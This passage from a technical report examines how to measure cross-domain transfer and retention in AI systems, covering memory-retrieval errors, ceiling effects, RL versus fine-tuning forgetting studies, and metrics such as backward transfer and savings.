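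The worst cases tend to involve tasks that look alike but need opposite actions. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STRATA*, give the example of heating and cooling a substance. A memory search retrieves the wrong procedure because nearly all the words match, and the agent follows it. On one family of science tasks, an agent with an ordinary flat memory scored −100 where an agent without memory succeeded. Zhu and colleagues then linked opposite procedures in their own memory system, so that retrieving one also brought up a warning about the other. The average science score rose from 78.7 to 96.7, which supports their explanation.

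Whether a memory helps can also depend on its form. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories from other coding benchmarks. On a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 31.5 percent without memory, 27.0 percent with raw records of past commands and their results, and 36.0 percent with short general insights from past work. The researchers attribute the drop with raw records to details that did not fit the new tasks. An evaluator who tested only the raw records might have concluded that memories from one domain could not help in another.

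An average score can hide negative transfer. Suppose half the warehouse's orders are for tinned goods, which ship oldest first, and half are for perishable food, which ships by expiry date. The fresh copy gets 60 percent right on both. The accounting copy gets 80 percent on tinned goods and 45 percent on perishable food, for an average of 62.5 percent. The average shows a small positive transfer of 2.5 points, but it combines a 20-point gain on tinned goods with a 15-point loss on perishable food. The company would want to know about that loss before using the accounting copy, because food could spoil.

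Scores on tasks that resemble the learned ones but need a different method should be reported separately. Yang and colleagues recommend such tasks to test whether a system avoids using a learned strategy where it doesn't work. It also helps to count the kinds of task on which scores rose, stayed about the same or fell. *LifeMem* (2026) does this for the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, treating any change of up to five points as no change. That threshold should be higher when each kind of task has only a few items, because chance can then easily move a score by more than five points.

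Scoring rules can also hide negative transfer. Zeng and colleagues count negative scores on the science tasks as zero. If nine tasks score 80 and a tenth scores −100, the average is 62 with the raw scores but 72 under this rule. An evaluator looking for negative transfer should keep the raw scores.

The sequential curve shows whether the harm lasts. An accounting copy that starts ten points behind and catches up by round 3 has carried over a habit that a few corrections can fix. If it is still behind in round 5, the old lessons may be interfering with the new ones, and the evaluator should check which notes the copy consults before it makes mistakes.

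### When there is little left to gain

If a fresh copy already fills 95 percent of orders correctly, accounting experience can raise its score by at most five points but can lower it by as much as 95. Strong systems often have this little room to improve. *VibeMemBench* tested 1,332 combinations of task, model and memory system. In 42 percent of them, the model had solved the task in all four attempts without memory, so a memory record could only lower its score.

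*VibeMemBench* also found that the same record could help one model and harm another. In 118 cases, a record changed the results of both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code, and in 64 of those it improved one model's result and worsened the other's. In 61 of the 64, the model that improved had the lower score before the record. *VibeMemBench* attributes this to differences in how much each model had left to gain.

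Chance would produce some of the same pattern. A model whose true success rate on a task is 90 percent will succeed in all four attempts about 66 percent of the time. If it then receives a record that has no effect, it will succeed in 3.6 of the next four attempts on average, which looks like a small loss compared with the first four. Models that were unlucky at first will seem to gain for the same reason. To avoid this, the evaluator should use one set of runs to decide which tasks are near the ceiling and a separate set to measure the effect of the lesson.

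The usual remedy for a high starting success rate is a harder target domain. *PlugMem* uses shopping and software-project websites partly because agents already had low success rates there. Where the target can't change, it helps to report the share of remaining errors that disappeared. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, general insights raised GPT-5-mini's success on a set of programming problems from 91 to 93 percent, which removed 22 percent of the failures. Both figures reflect a difference of only two problems out of 100, so the 22 percent reduction is no more certain than the two-point gain.

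Effort is another possible measure of transfer, since a system that succeeds every time may still learn to succeed in fewer steps. This measure also needs the irrelevant control. In *VibeMemBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average fell from 50.3 steps to 47.6 with the useful record, but it fell to 47.1 with the irrelevant passage, so the reduction isn't evidence of transfer. GLM-5's average fell from 77.1 steps to 66.2 with the useful record and to 69.3 with the irrelevant passage, so only about three of the eleven steps saved can be attributed to the record's content.

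Ceilings also distort comparisons between systems. *LifeMem* found that experience brought larger gains to weaker base models. That could mean weaker models depend more on experience, or only that they had more room to improve. To compare how well two systems transfer, the evaluator can adjust the difficulty for each system, as with near and far targets, until a fresh copy of each scores about 50 percent. If the stronger system still fills nearly every order correctly without the accounting lesson, the evaluator should record the result as "not measurable with this target" and leave it out of the average. Recording it as zero transfer would penalise the system for already being good at the job.

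## What transfer tests have found in current AI systems

Most published tests of cross-domain transfer in AI systems report a gain. Few include the controls described in the previous section, so the gain may come from general working habits, extra computation or practice with the answer format rather than from anything the system learned about the source domain. The most likely explanation depends partly on whether the system stored what it learned in its weights, in external memory, or in the files and history of a long working session.

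### Lessons in the weights

Researchers usually test this kind of transfer with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Then the researchers test the model in domains it didn't train on.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights, on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, then tested it on all four. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table gives the change in accuracy during training, in percentage points.

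| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The large gains in mathematics are weaker evidence of transfer than they look, because the training domain hardly mattered. Copies trained on the other domains gained 18 to 24 points in mathematics, and the copy trained on mathematics gained only 1.5 to 7.5 points more. In effect, each training domain is an irrelevant-experience control for the others. Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's initial training already included a lot of mathematics, so practice in almost anything could bring the ability out. They think it included much less logic and far fewer puzzles, and training on other domains added only 2 to 13 points in those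 areas.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found similar transfer from a more distant source. Reinforcement learning on chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 percent, which the paper attributes to a shared skill in satisfying constraints. But the model remained poor at the games, so much of the gain probably came from something more general.

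Some of these gains may come from better answer formatting. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing should score about 25 percent. The copies began at 8 to 11 percent, which suggests that they often failed to give a readable answer. After training on mathematics or logic, they scored 20 and 22 percent, still worse than guessing, so their gains of 9 and 13 points may not reflect any improvement in science.

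*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) illustrates how large the format effect can be. Its model scored 13 percent on a set of 500 mathematics problems before training, largely because its answers didn't follow the required template. Training on example solutions to a different task, finding counterexamples, taught it the template and raised its score to 55 percent. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65 percent. The paper attributes the transfer to reinforcement learning, which accounts for 10 of the 52 points gained.

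Yang, Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test on all 12 ordered pairs of their domains. They trained one copy of the model on the source domain and then the target, and compared it with a copy trained only on the target. Training on the source first helped in five pairs, by at most 2.5 points, and hurt in seven, by up to 7.6. The average effect was a loss of 1.2 points, even though the copies given both domains had more training in total. Most of the apparent transfer in the table therefore disappears once the model has been trained on the target.

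### Why the training studies disagree

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found much broader transfer, but it depended on the training method. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning and another with supervised fine-tuning, using the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, which in this case came from a larger model.

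On four tests of other kinds of reasoning, such as science, coding and planning, the average score rose from 30.2 percent to 51.0 percent with reinforcement learning and to 45.3 percent with fine-tuning. (The paper's table gives the reinforcement learning average as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.) On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, reinforcement learning raised the average from 45.7 to 53.2 percent, while fine-tuning lowered it to 21.1 percent. An audit of more than 20 published models showed a similar split. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal representations less, which may be why it did less damage.

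Format probably inflates the gain here too. Two thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning on the reasoning tests came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 percent. The fine-tuned models reached about 69 percent on the same test, so the gain seems to come from something that any of this training taught. Reinforcement learning raised scores on the other three tests by an average of 9.5 points.

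Huan and colleagues also report a transferability index, which divides the relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics. For other reasoning tasks, one fine-tuned model scored 741.5, against 79.6 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Yet the fine-tuned model got worse on two of the four reasoning tests. Its index was so high because it improved little in mathematics, which made the divisor small, and because its planning score started so low, which made the relative gain there large. The separate scores are therefore worth checking in such studies.

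Reinforcement learning does not guarantee transfer either. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) concludes that the gains from it are largely domain-specific. One coding model's performance in that study rose by 30.12 percent in its training domain but fell by 23.31 percent in unseen ones. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often reduced coding performance, whereas Huan and colleagues saw coding improve by 10.9 points.

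Whether training in one domain helps in others depends partly on the starting model. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, training on code improved performance on most other tasks for a model that could already follow instructions. A base model, which had received only its initial training, picked up the rigid format of code, and the evaluators' software had trouble extracting its answers to other questions.

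The amount of transfer a study finds also depends on the target task. A study that tests a Qwen model mainly on mathematics will tend to find transfer from almost any source, because the model already has the ability, while one that uses knights and knaves puzzles will find little. The distance between the training and test domains probably matters too, but the studies mostly judge it by domain names, which can mislead. Training on mathematics "helps puzzles" in one study and adds 3.8 points on puzzles in another, perhaps because the two use different puzzles.

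Where these studies report model sizes, the models are small by current standards, mostly with 3 to 14 billion weights. Outside researchers can't retrain the leading companies' models, so it isn't known whether the results apply to those models.

### Lessons in external memory

The household-to-science experiment by Zeng and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, covered seven memory systems. It also included a second pair of domains, in which agents first answered questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA) and then checked whether claims were true (FEVER). All the agents used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

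The table gives the effect of the source memory in percentage points. The frozen columns compare each system with the plain model, which scored 48.8 percent on science and 59.3 percent on claims. The sequential columns compare each system with the same system starting from an empty memory.

| Memory system | Science, frozen | Science, sequential | Claims, frozen | Claims, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
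| HiAgent | −6.1 | +0.1 | +2.5 | −5.8 |
| mem0 | +2.9 | −28.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| A-Mem | −6.7 | −8.0 | −3.5 | 0.0 |
| Letta | −8.0 | −4.8 | +0.6 | −9.9 |
| ReasoningBank | +4.5 | −11.2 | −3.5 | −2.1 |
| ACE | +13.9 | +14.0 | −1.4 | +2.0 |
| Hippocam | +30.1 | +19.2 | +2.5 | +6.0 |

Only ACE and Hippocam gained in both sequential tests. ACE keeps a playbook of advice that it revises after each task. Hippocam, the researchers' own system, divides work into nested goals. When the agent finishes a goal, Hippocam replaces the record of the work with a summary of the results and lessons. It later merges these summaries into shorter, more abstract ones, but keeps the originals so the agent can recover details.

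Hippocam's 30.1-point gain over the plain model overstates what its household memory contributed. The plain model also lacked Hippocam's harness, which guides the agent within each task. The 19.2-point difference is a better estimate because both runs used Hippocam.

Even that gain may have little to do with knowledge of households or science. Both simulations require an agent to move between rooms, open containers and handle objects by typing commands, so a lesson about searching a room efficiently would help in either. A control with a memory of experience from an unrelated text game could have shown how much of the gain came from such habits, but Zeng and colleagues report no such control.

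The comparison also didn't match computation across systems. The frozen science test cost $2.27 with Hippocam and $0.06 with mem0. Spending alone doesn't explain Hippocam's lead, since HiAgent and Letta cost slightly more and did worse than the plain model, but the extra computation may still have helped a system that used it well.

The results on checking claims are much weaker. Hippocam's sequential gain fell from six points to two when answers were extracted with a different method. Most scores in that test are about two points apart, so six points may represent only three claims. Zeng and colleagues found that the plain model already did well on clearly true or false claims, and that most of its errors involved claims with too little evidence to judge. Practice answering questions may not teach an agent when to say that the evidence is insufficient.

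Tang and colleagues report six gains for their system, MSCE, ranging from 2.56 to 5.13 points. MSCE turns records of past work into procedures and promotes the useful ones to skills. For example, after two failed software installations on different operating systems, it might learn to find the missing library, install it with the operating system's own tool, and try again. This helps in many kinds of technical work, so gains from such skills needn't involve knowledge of the source domain.

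The tests were also small. The programming test has 39 tasks, according to the benchmark's website, EverMind's *EvoAgentBench*. The smallest and largest gains, 2.56 and 5.13 points, are equivalent to solving one and two more tasks. With a success rate near 60 percent, chance alone can move a score on 39 tasks by about 15 points either way.

All six pairs showed gains, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the pairs were not independent. Two of them had programming as the target, so an unluckily low baseline score there would inflate both gains. Extra computation during the test probably doesn't explain the gains in the four pairs where costs fell. The extra practice mentioned in the previous section remains a possible explanation.

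Memory does not reliably improve performance even when the source and target tasks come from the same domain. EverMind's website gives results for 80 combinations of agent framework, model size, domain and memory method. Stored experience raised the score in 42 of them, lowered it in 35 and made no difference in three. In mathematics, it lowered the score in 13 of 16. According to EverMind, this happens because problems from different branches share words such as "triangle" and "vertex", so the search finds a method for the wrong kind of problem.

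In *EvoAgentBench*, a paper on a four-domain version of the benchmark, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) extracted procedures from past attempts, had experts review the uncertain ones, and matched them to the test tasks. These curated procedures improved performance in all four domains, while no automatic method improved it in every setting. The agents could apparently use a good procedure when given one, so the weak points are more likely to be recording procedures and retrieving them.

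### Lessons from earlier research tasks

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, asked whether agents carry anything from one machine-learning research task to the next. In each task, the agent had 30 minutes to build a predictive model, such as one for electricity demand. A stateful agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier tasks, while a stateless copy started each task afresh with the same data and time limit. Five agents each did 32 tasks in which earlier tasks could help.

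Qin and colleagues converted all results to a scale from 0 to 100 and measured efficiency by averaging the best score so far over the full 30 minutes, counting zero until the first valid solution. If an agent's first valid solution scores 80 at 6 minutes and the agent never improves on it, its efficiency is 80 × 24/30 = 64. If the agent takes 12 minutes to find the same solution, its efficiency is 48. A stateful agent can therefore gain 16 points of efficiency by finding the same solution sooner.

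| Agent | Efficiency gain | Gain without the wait for a first solution | Gain in final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +6.6 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Apart from Sonnet 4.6, the agents mostly just started sooner when they had their history. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution after 9.5 minutes with its history and 18.7 minutes without it. Reusing code or knowing how to submit a solution can save that much time. Averaged over the agents, the best score found was 24.0 points higher with the history after a quarter of the time, but only 1.2 points higher at the deadline.

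Sonnet 4.6's better final results came mainly from two of the nine task groups, finding equations that fit data and forecasting energy use. In the other seven, it gained about 1.2 points on average. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs. When Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, the efficiency gain varied by up to 7.14 points, more than its average of 6.1 points. The smaller efficiency gains in the table could therefore be due to chance.

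This study included a control for irrelevant experience, though only on the energy tasks. Four agents began each task in a new session. In some runs they had cards summarising experiments from earlier energy tasks, in some they had cards from unrelated tasks, and in others they had no cards. Relevant cards improved Sonnet 4.6's final result by 14.7 points compared with no cards, and unrelated cards improved it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8 points. Across all four agents, relevant cards added about 5.1 points and unrelated cards about 5.6.

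The improvement therefore can't be credited to lessons about energy data. However, the unrelated cards may have contained useful general advice, since some came from other forecasting tasks. Each agent was also tested on only four tasks.

Relevant cards did change how the agents worked. Three of the four agents' first solutions scored 2.6 to 5.9 points higher with relevant cards than with unrelated ones. On a solar-power task, an OpenAI agent got the idea of looking for a daily cycle from its cards, then checked the new data and corrected the cycle's length. On another task, Sonnet 4.6 read cards that seemed to describe the dataset it was working on, settled on the type of model they recommended, and did worse than it had with unrelated cards or none.

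Some lessons were only about how to work. After Opus 5 ran out of time on one task without submitting anything, it made a note to save a valid solution within about three minutes. It did this on the next task, but then explored too little and finished behind the stateless copy.

### How large transfer is and how far it reaches

The table compares the studies that reported enough detail to judge their controls.

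| Study | Effect on the target | Irrelevant-experience control | What else could explain a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | +2.3 to +24.2 points before training on the target, −7.6 to +2.5 after | Yes, in effect, from the other sources | Earlier knowledge of mathematics, answer format |
| Huan and colleagues | +20.8 points on other reasoning and +7.6 on other tasks, with reinforcement learning | No | Answer format |
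| Zeng and colleagues | −28.1 to +19.2 points in sequential tests | No | Habits for text simulations, extra computation |
| Tang and colleagues | +2.6 to +5.1 points | No | More practice in total, chance |
| Qin and colleagues | −0.9 to +7.6 points in final results | Yes, on one group of tasks | Reused code, an earlier start, general advice |

When both copies could learn the target, the source lesson usually raised or lowered the final score by only a few points. The main exceptions were the sequential science tests, where the source memory raised Hippocam's score by 19.2 points and ACE's by 14.0 but lowered mem0's by 28.1 and ReasoningBank's by 11.2. In the other studies, the largest gains appeared before the system had learned much about the target, as with the mathematics scores and the first minutes of the research tasks. These early gains might still be valuable to a company that needs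 useful work on the first day.

Transfer seems to weaken as the distance between tasks grows, but the evidence is thin. In the research study, efficiency improved by about 20 points on artificial tasks that all used the same data and by 3.7 points on forecasting tasks with different datasets, but by about 11 points on tasks with unrelated tables of real data. Hippocam gained more between two text simulations than between two tasks that both used Wikipedia. These results don't isolate the effect of distance, because none of the experiments used target tasks graded by distance and matched for difficulty.

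The largest gap in the memory studies is that none of them tests far transfer with an irrelevant-experience control. The study by Qin and colleagues has the control, but all its tasks are in machine learning. Continual Learning Bench and AgentCL, two benchmarks for learning over a series of tasks, also stay within related tasks. None of the studies in the table used the design from the invoice and warehouse example, which teaches an invented rule and then tests whether the system applies it in a domain with a different vocabulary.

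Researchers also haven't tested whether the same lesson transfers better from weights or from external memory. Existing results can't settle this because the studies of weights used small models and thousands of problems, while the memory studies used larger models and far fewer tasks. The transfer tests also followed the source lesson without a long stretch of unrelated work in between, so they don't show whether an assistant that can apply its accounting lesson in the warehouse in March could still do so in June.

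## Measuring retention over time and through later learning

Fixed weights do not decay, so waiting until June to retest the assistant on its March lesson, as one would with a person, changes little by itself. The result will depend mostly on what the system learned in the meantime.

### Separating delay from interference

An AI system can often do a week's work in an hour, so an evaluator can separate the effects of delay from those of interference. Psychologists can hardly do this, because people keep learning while they wait. Suppose the assistant has an external memory and books 40 percent of payments correctly before it learns the payment rule. Four copies learn the rule and then take the same test under different conditions.

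| | Tested within the hour | Tested after a week |
|---|---|---|
| No later work | 90% | 90% |
| 500 later tasks | 72% | 72% |

The later tasks lowered the score by 18 points, and the passing of a week had no effect. If the last copy had scored 60 percent, the additional 12-point drop would suggest a cause tied to elapsed time, such as a setting that deletes notes after five days.

A fifth, untaught copy should also do the 500 tasks. If its score on payments rises from 40 to 50 percent, the 72 percent overstates what the other copies retained from the lesson.

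Retention depends on the content of the later work as well as the amount. Five hundred customer emails might leave the payment rule intact. But the company settles its suppliers' invoices newest first, and handling 50 of those payments could make the assistant start settling customers' invoices the same way. Notes about the two rules share most of their words, so a memory search can easily return the wrong one. If the later work in a test is all unrelated to the rule, a system with external memory will probably look more reliable than it is.

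### Forgetting curves and savings

Human memory fades in a fairly regular way. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much less time he needed to learn them again. He saved about 58 percent of the original time after 20 minutes, 34 percent after a day and 21 percent after a month, so most of the loss came early. Psychologists still disagree about how much of this forgetting comes from time itself and how much from interference.

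For a machine, it makes more sense to plot the score against the amount of later learning. Tests after 100, 500 and 2,000 later tasks would show whether the losses level off or continue.

Ebbinghaus's savings measure is also useful for machines, because it can detect learning that an ordinary test misses. The formula is

savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) ÷ effort to learn.

Suppose the assistant needed 20 corrected examples in March to reach 90 percent on payments. By June its score has fallen all the way back to 40 percent, but it reaches 90 percent again after eight examples. The savings are (20 − 8) ÷ 20, or 60 percent, so the assistant had retained some of what it learned in March.

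Some of that saving may come from general practice. If a copy that did all the same later work without the March lesson needs 16 examples in June, the fairer figure is (16 − 8) ÷ 16, or 50 percent. The evaluator should measure savings on spare copies, since relearning changes the system under test.

### The accuracy table

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced the usual way to measure retention when a system learns several tasks in turn. The evaluator tests the system on every task after it finishes learning each one. If the company trains the assistant's weights on payments, then tax forms, then payroll, the evaluator tests the assistant on all three after each stage of training.

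| Tested after | Payments | Tax forms | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 25 | 20 |
| Task 1, payments | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Task 2, tax forms | 70 | 85 | 35 |
| Task 3, payroll | 60 | 75 | 90 |

Let *R*(*i*, *j*) be the score on task *j* after training on task *i*, *b*(*j*) the untrained score on task *j*, and *T* the number of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define three measures:

- Average accuracy is the mean of *R*(*T*, *i*) over all tasks. Here it is (60 + 75 + 90) ÷ 3 = 75.
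- Backward transfer is the mean of *R*(*T*, *i*) − *R*(*i*, *i*) over all tasks except the last. Here it is ((60 − 80) + (75 − 85)) ÷ 2 = −15.
- Forward transfer is the mean of *R*(*i* − 1, *i*) − *b*(*i*) over all tasks except the first. Here it is ((30 − 25) + (35 − 20)) ÷ 2 = 10.

Later training lowered the assistant's scores on tasks it had already learned by an average of 15 points. On new tasks it had not yet practised, its scores were an average of 10 points higher because of earlier training.

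Backward transfer averages net effects, so losses on some tasks can cancel gains on others. If payments had ended at 90 and tax forms at 75, backward transfer would be zero, even though the assistant had become worse at tax forms. The full table is small enough to publish in most reports.

A system can also do well on backward transfer by learning little, because it then has little to forget. In one of the 2017 experiments, a small network learned to read handwritten digits rotated by 20 different angles, one angle after another. With a single pass over the examples, its average accuracy was 53 percent and its backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, the figures were 43 percent and −40 points. The network lost five times as many points with five passes, but the figures imply that it had also learned more, with an average score just after learning each task of about 81 percent, compared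 with about 61 percent with one pass.

Smaller, separate networks, one for each angle, forgot nothing but averaged only 56 percent. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which stores some old examples and avoids weight changes that would increase the error on them, reached 86 percent with a backward transfer of +5 points.

The 2017 baseline for forward transfer is the score of a network with random weights, which suits a network trained from scratch. A language model already has a great deal of knowledge, so its baseline should be its own score just before the first task. Forward transfer also measures only an initial advantage, with the limits described earlier.

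Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, use "forward transfer" for a different quantity, the improvement from training on the task itself, *R*(*i*, *i*) − *R*(*i* − 1, *i*). In the example, this is 55 points for both tax forms and payroll, so the same table gives a forward transfer of 10 by the 2017 measure and 55 by the 2026 one. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If tax training had raised the payroll score to 50 rather than 35, the 2017 measure would rise to 17.5 and the 2026 one would fall to 47.5. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a measure of plasticity, but readers who compare published figures may not notice that the formulas differ.

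### The durable learning index

Reynolds's durable learning index is a simpler measure of how well a system retains what it was taught. The evaluator teaches an item, tests it immediately, and tests it again after 24, 72 and 168 hours, each time in a new session without tools. The evaluator then divides each later score by the first, caps the result at 1, and averages the results over all delays and items.

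If an item scores 0.90 after teaching and then 0.81, 0.63 and 0.45, the ratios are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, and the index is 0.70. Only a system that kept changing during the week could produce scores like these.

The index never subtracts what the system could do before the lesson. Suppose it would have scored 0.40 on this item without any teaching. The lesson then added 0.50, and the share of this new learning that remains is

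(later score − score before teaching) ÷ (score after teaching − score before teaching).

| Delay | Score | Reynolds's ratio | Share of new learning retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 72 hours | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 168 hours | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.46 |

After a week the system has lost nine tenths of what it learned, but the index counts half of it as retained. A system that forgot the whole lesson as soon as the session ended would score 0.40 every time, and its index would still be 0.44.

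Reynolds excludes items with a "baseline accuracy" below 0.1 or above 0.95, but it isn't clear whether this means accuracy before or after teaching. If it means before, the rule excludes invented facts that no system could already know, which are the best test items. If it means after, the rule excludes everything the system learned almost perfectly. The item in the example would be kept either way.

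Capping the score at 1 causes a smaller error. Chance moves scores up and down, but the cap removes only the upward movements, so a system with perfect retention will usually score a little below 1.

The corrected share becomes unstable when the lesson raised the score only slightly. If a score rose from 0.80 to 0.85, a later fall or rise of 0.05 could make retention look like 0 or 200 percent. Adding up the scores over all items before dividing avoids most of this instability. Where possible, the evaluator should also replace the pre-teaching score with the score of an untaught copy tested at the same time as the taught one.

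### Forgetting when a model trains further

Based on measurements like these, researchers disagree about which training methods make language models forget: supervised fine-tuning on worked answers or reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Huan and colleagues compared the same two methods for transfer.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one kind of task with each method, then tested them on other tasks, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

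| Model | Trained on | Supervised: new task | Supervised: other tasks | Reinforcement: new task | Reinforcement: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
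| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Supervised training lowered scores on the other tasks by an average of about 25 points, and reinforcement learning lowered them by about half a point. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers came from. Supervised training caused little or no forgetting when it used answers that the model generated afresh at the start of each pass. Answers generated only once, before training, did not give the same protection.

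Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's probabilities for its answers to the new task, and they predict it by measuring that shift with KL divergence. This measure explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71 percent in language models.

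The image network had to label even digits with any even number and odd digits with any odd one, so many labelings were correct. When the researchers chose the correct labels that required the least change, supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On this account, forgetting depends on how much the network changes, and reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it tends to find a solution that requires little change.

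The prediction is useful, but Chen and colleagues found that it did not always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a study of a model with three billion weights, also treats divergence as an incomplete predictor. It found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that forgetting in supervised training comes from the training settings and is not inherent to the method. The settings that matter most are the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples per update. In one comparison, a gentler setting scored about one point lower on the new task but kept nine more points on the old ones.

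Joshi and colleagues also repeated the worst case in the table above, in which Llama lost 38.5 points. When they lowered the learning rate and reduced the batch size, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, in a version of supervised training that used the model's own initial answers, but the model then learned too little. The smaller batch size may explain the difference, because it gives the model more updates for the same number of examples.

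Learning from the model's own answers still seems to have an advantage on some tasks. Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answer and a copy of the model that can see a worked example corrects it. When they allowed a loss of up to three points on old abilities, the two methods did about equally well on science questions (gains of 35.6 and 36.0 points) and on using tools (28.5 for both). On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 18.5 points, compared with 7.3 for supervised training.

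So a forgetting score describes a whole training recipe, and comparing two methods is fair only if the evaluator has tuned both for retention and new learning. A simple way to do this is to fix an acceptable loss in advance, as in the three-point example. One supervised run by Joshi and colleagues ended with 64 percent on tool use and would have looked like a success if judged only on that new task, but the model had catastrophically forgotten the science it learned just before.

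The choice of retention tests also affects the result. Most of the loss in these experiments was in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, mathematics or an answer that followed instructions. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense fell much less, so an evaluator who used only those would have missed most of the loss. But evaluators may not need a complete set of tests, since Joshi and colleagues arrived at the same settings using three of the nine areas (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) as they did using all nine.

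Another remedy is to mix old material into the new training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying data from a model's initial training greatly reduces forgetting and allows a high learning rate, whereas a low learning rate needs many more updates. A company that doesn't have the original data can have the model generate similar data. An evaluator should record any replay, because it means the system has practised the old material during the interval.

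The language models in the main experiments had at most 14 billion weights. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether the relationship they found between divergence and forgetting holds for frontier models.

### How much of the loss is recoverable

A model may still have knowledge that it has stopped using. Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt can bring it back. Kim, Lee and colleagues measured how much of this knowledge could be recovered by looking for forgetting in three places.

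A language model's last layer, its output head, turns the internal state into words or labels. The ordinary test of retention uses this head, which has changed along with the rest of the model during training. A second test fits a new, simple classifier to the internal states to see whether the information is still there. A third measures how well the internal states for different categories separate from each other, without using a classifier.

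In experiments where models learned to classify topics, customer requests and relations between words, the ordinary test indicated severe forgetting and the new classifier indicated almost none. The third test fell in between, which suggests that the internal states had shifted but kept most of the old distinctions.

Kim, Lee and colleagues then froze the rest of the model and retrained only the output head. After plain training on one task after another, average accuracy was 11.1 percent. Retraining the head raised it to 74.7 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for a model trained on all the tasks together. The head therefore accounted for (74.7 − 11.1) ÷ (96.4 − 11.1), or about 75 percent, of the gap. For three methods that use replay or distillation to protect old knowledge, it accounted for 96 to 99 percent.

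These percentages probably overstate how much the models had remembered. The researchers retrained the head on examples of each task before testing that task, so part of the recovery could be new learning. Some of their other results support this. In one case, a model with a retrained head scored only about five points lower on average before training on a task than after, so most of its ability on those tasks didn't depend on earlier training on them. A savings test has the same problem, and in both cases the solution is to compare the result with that of a copy that never had the lesson.

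A more practical version retrained the head once, with about one stored example per category. This raised the final accuracy of a model with one billion weights by an average of 23.8 points. A company whose assistant has begun paying disputed invoices could try something similar before repeating the whole March training.

### Conversational memory tests

Most published results for systems that keep their lessons in external memory come from tests of long conversations. The best known, *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), contains 500 questions about facts from a user's past chats with an assistant. The user often mentions the fact in passing, for example by asking about insurance for a new car. Some questions require combining several sessions, working out dates, using the latest version of a fact that has changed, or saying that the user never mentioned something.

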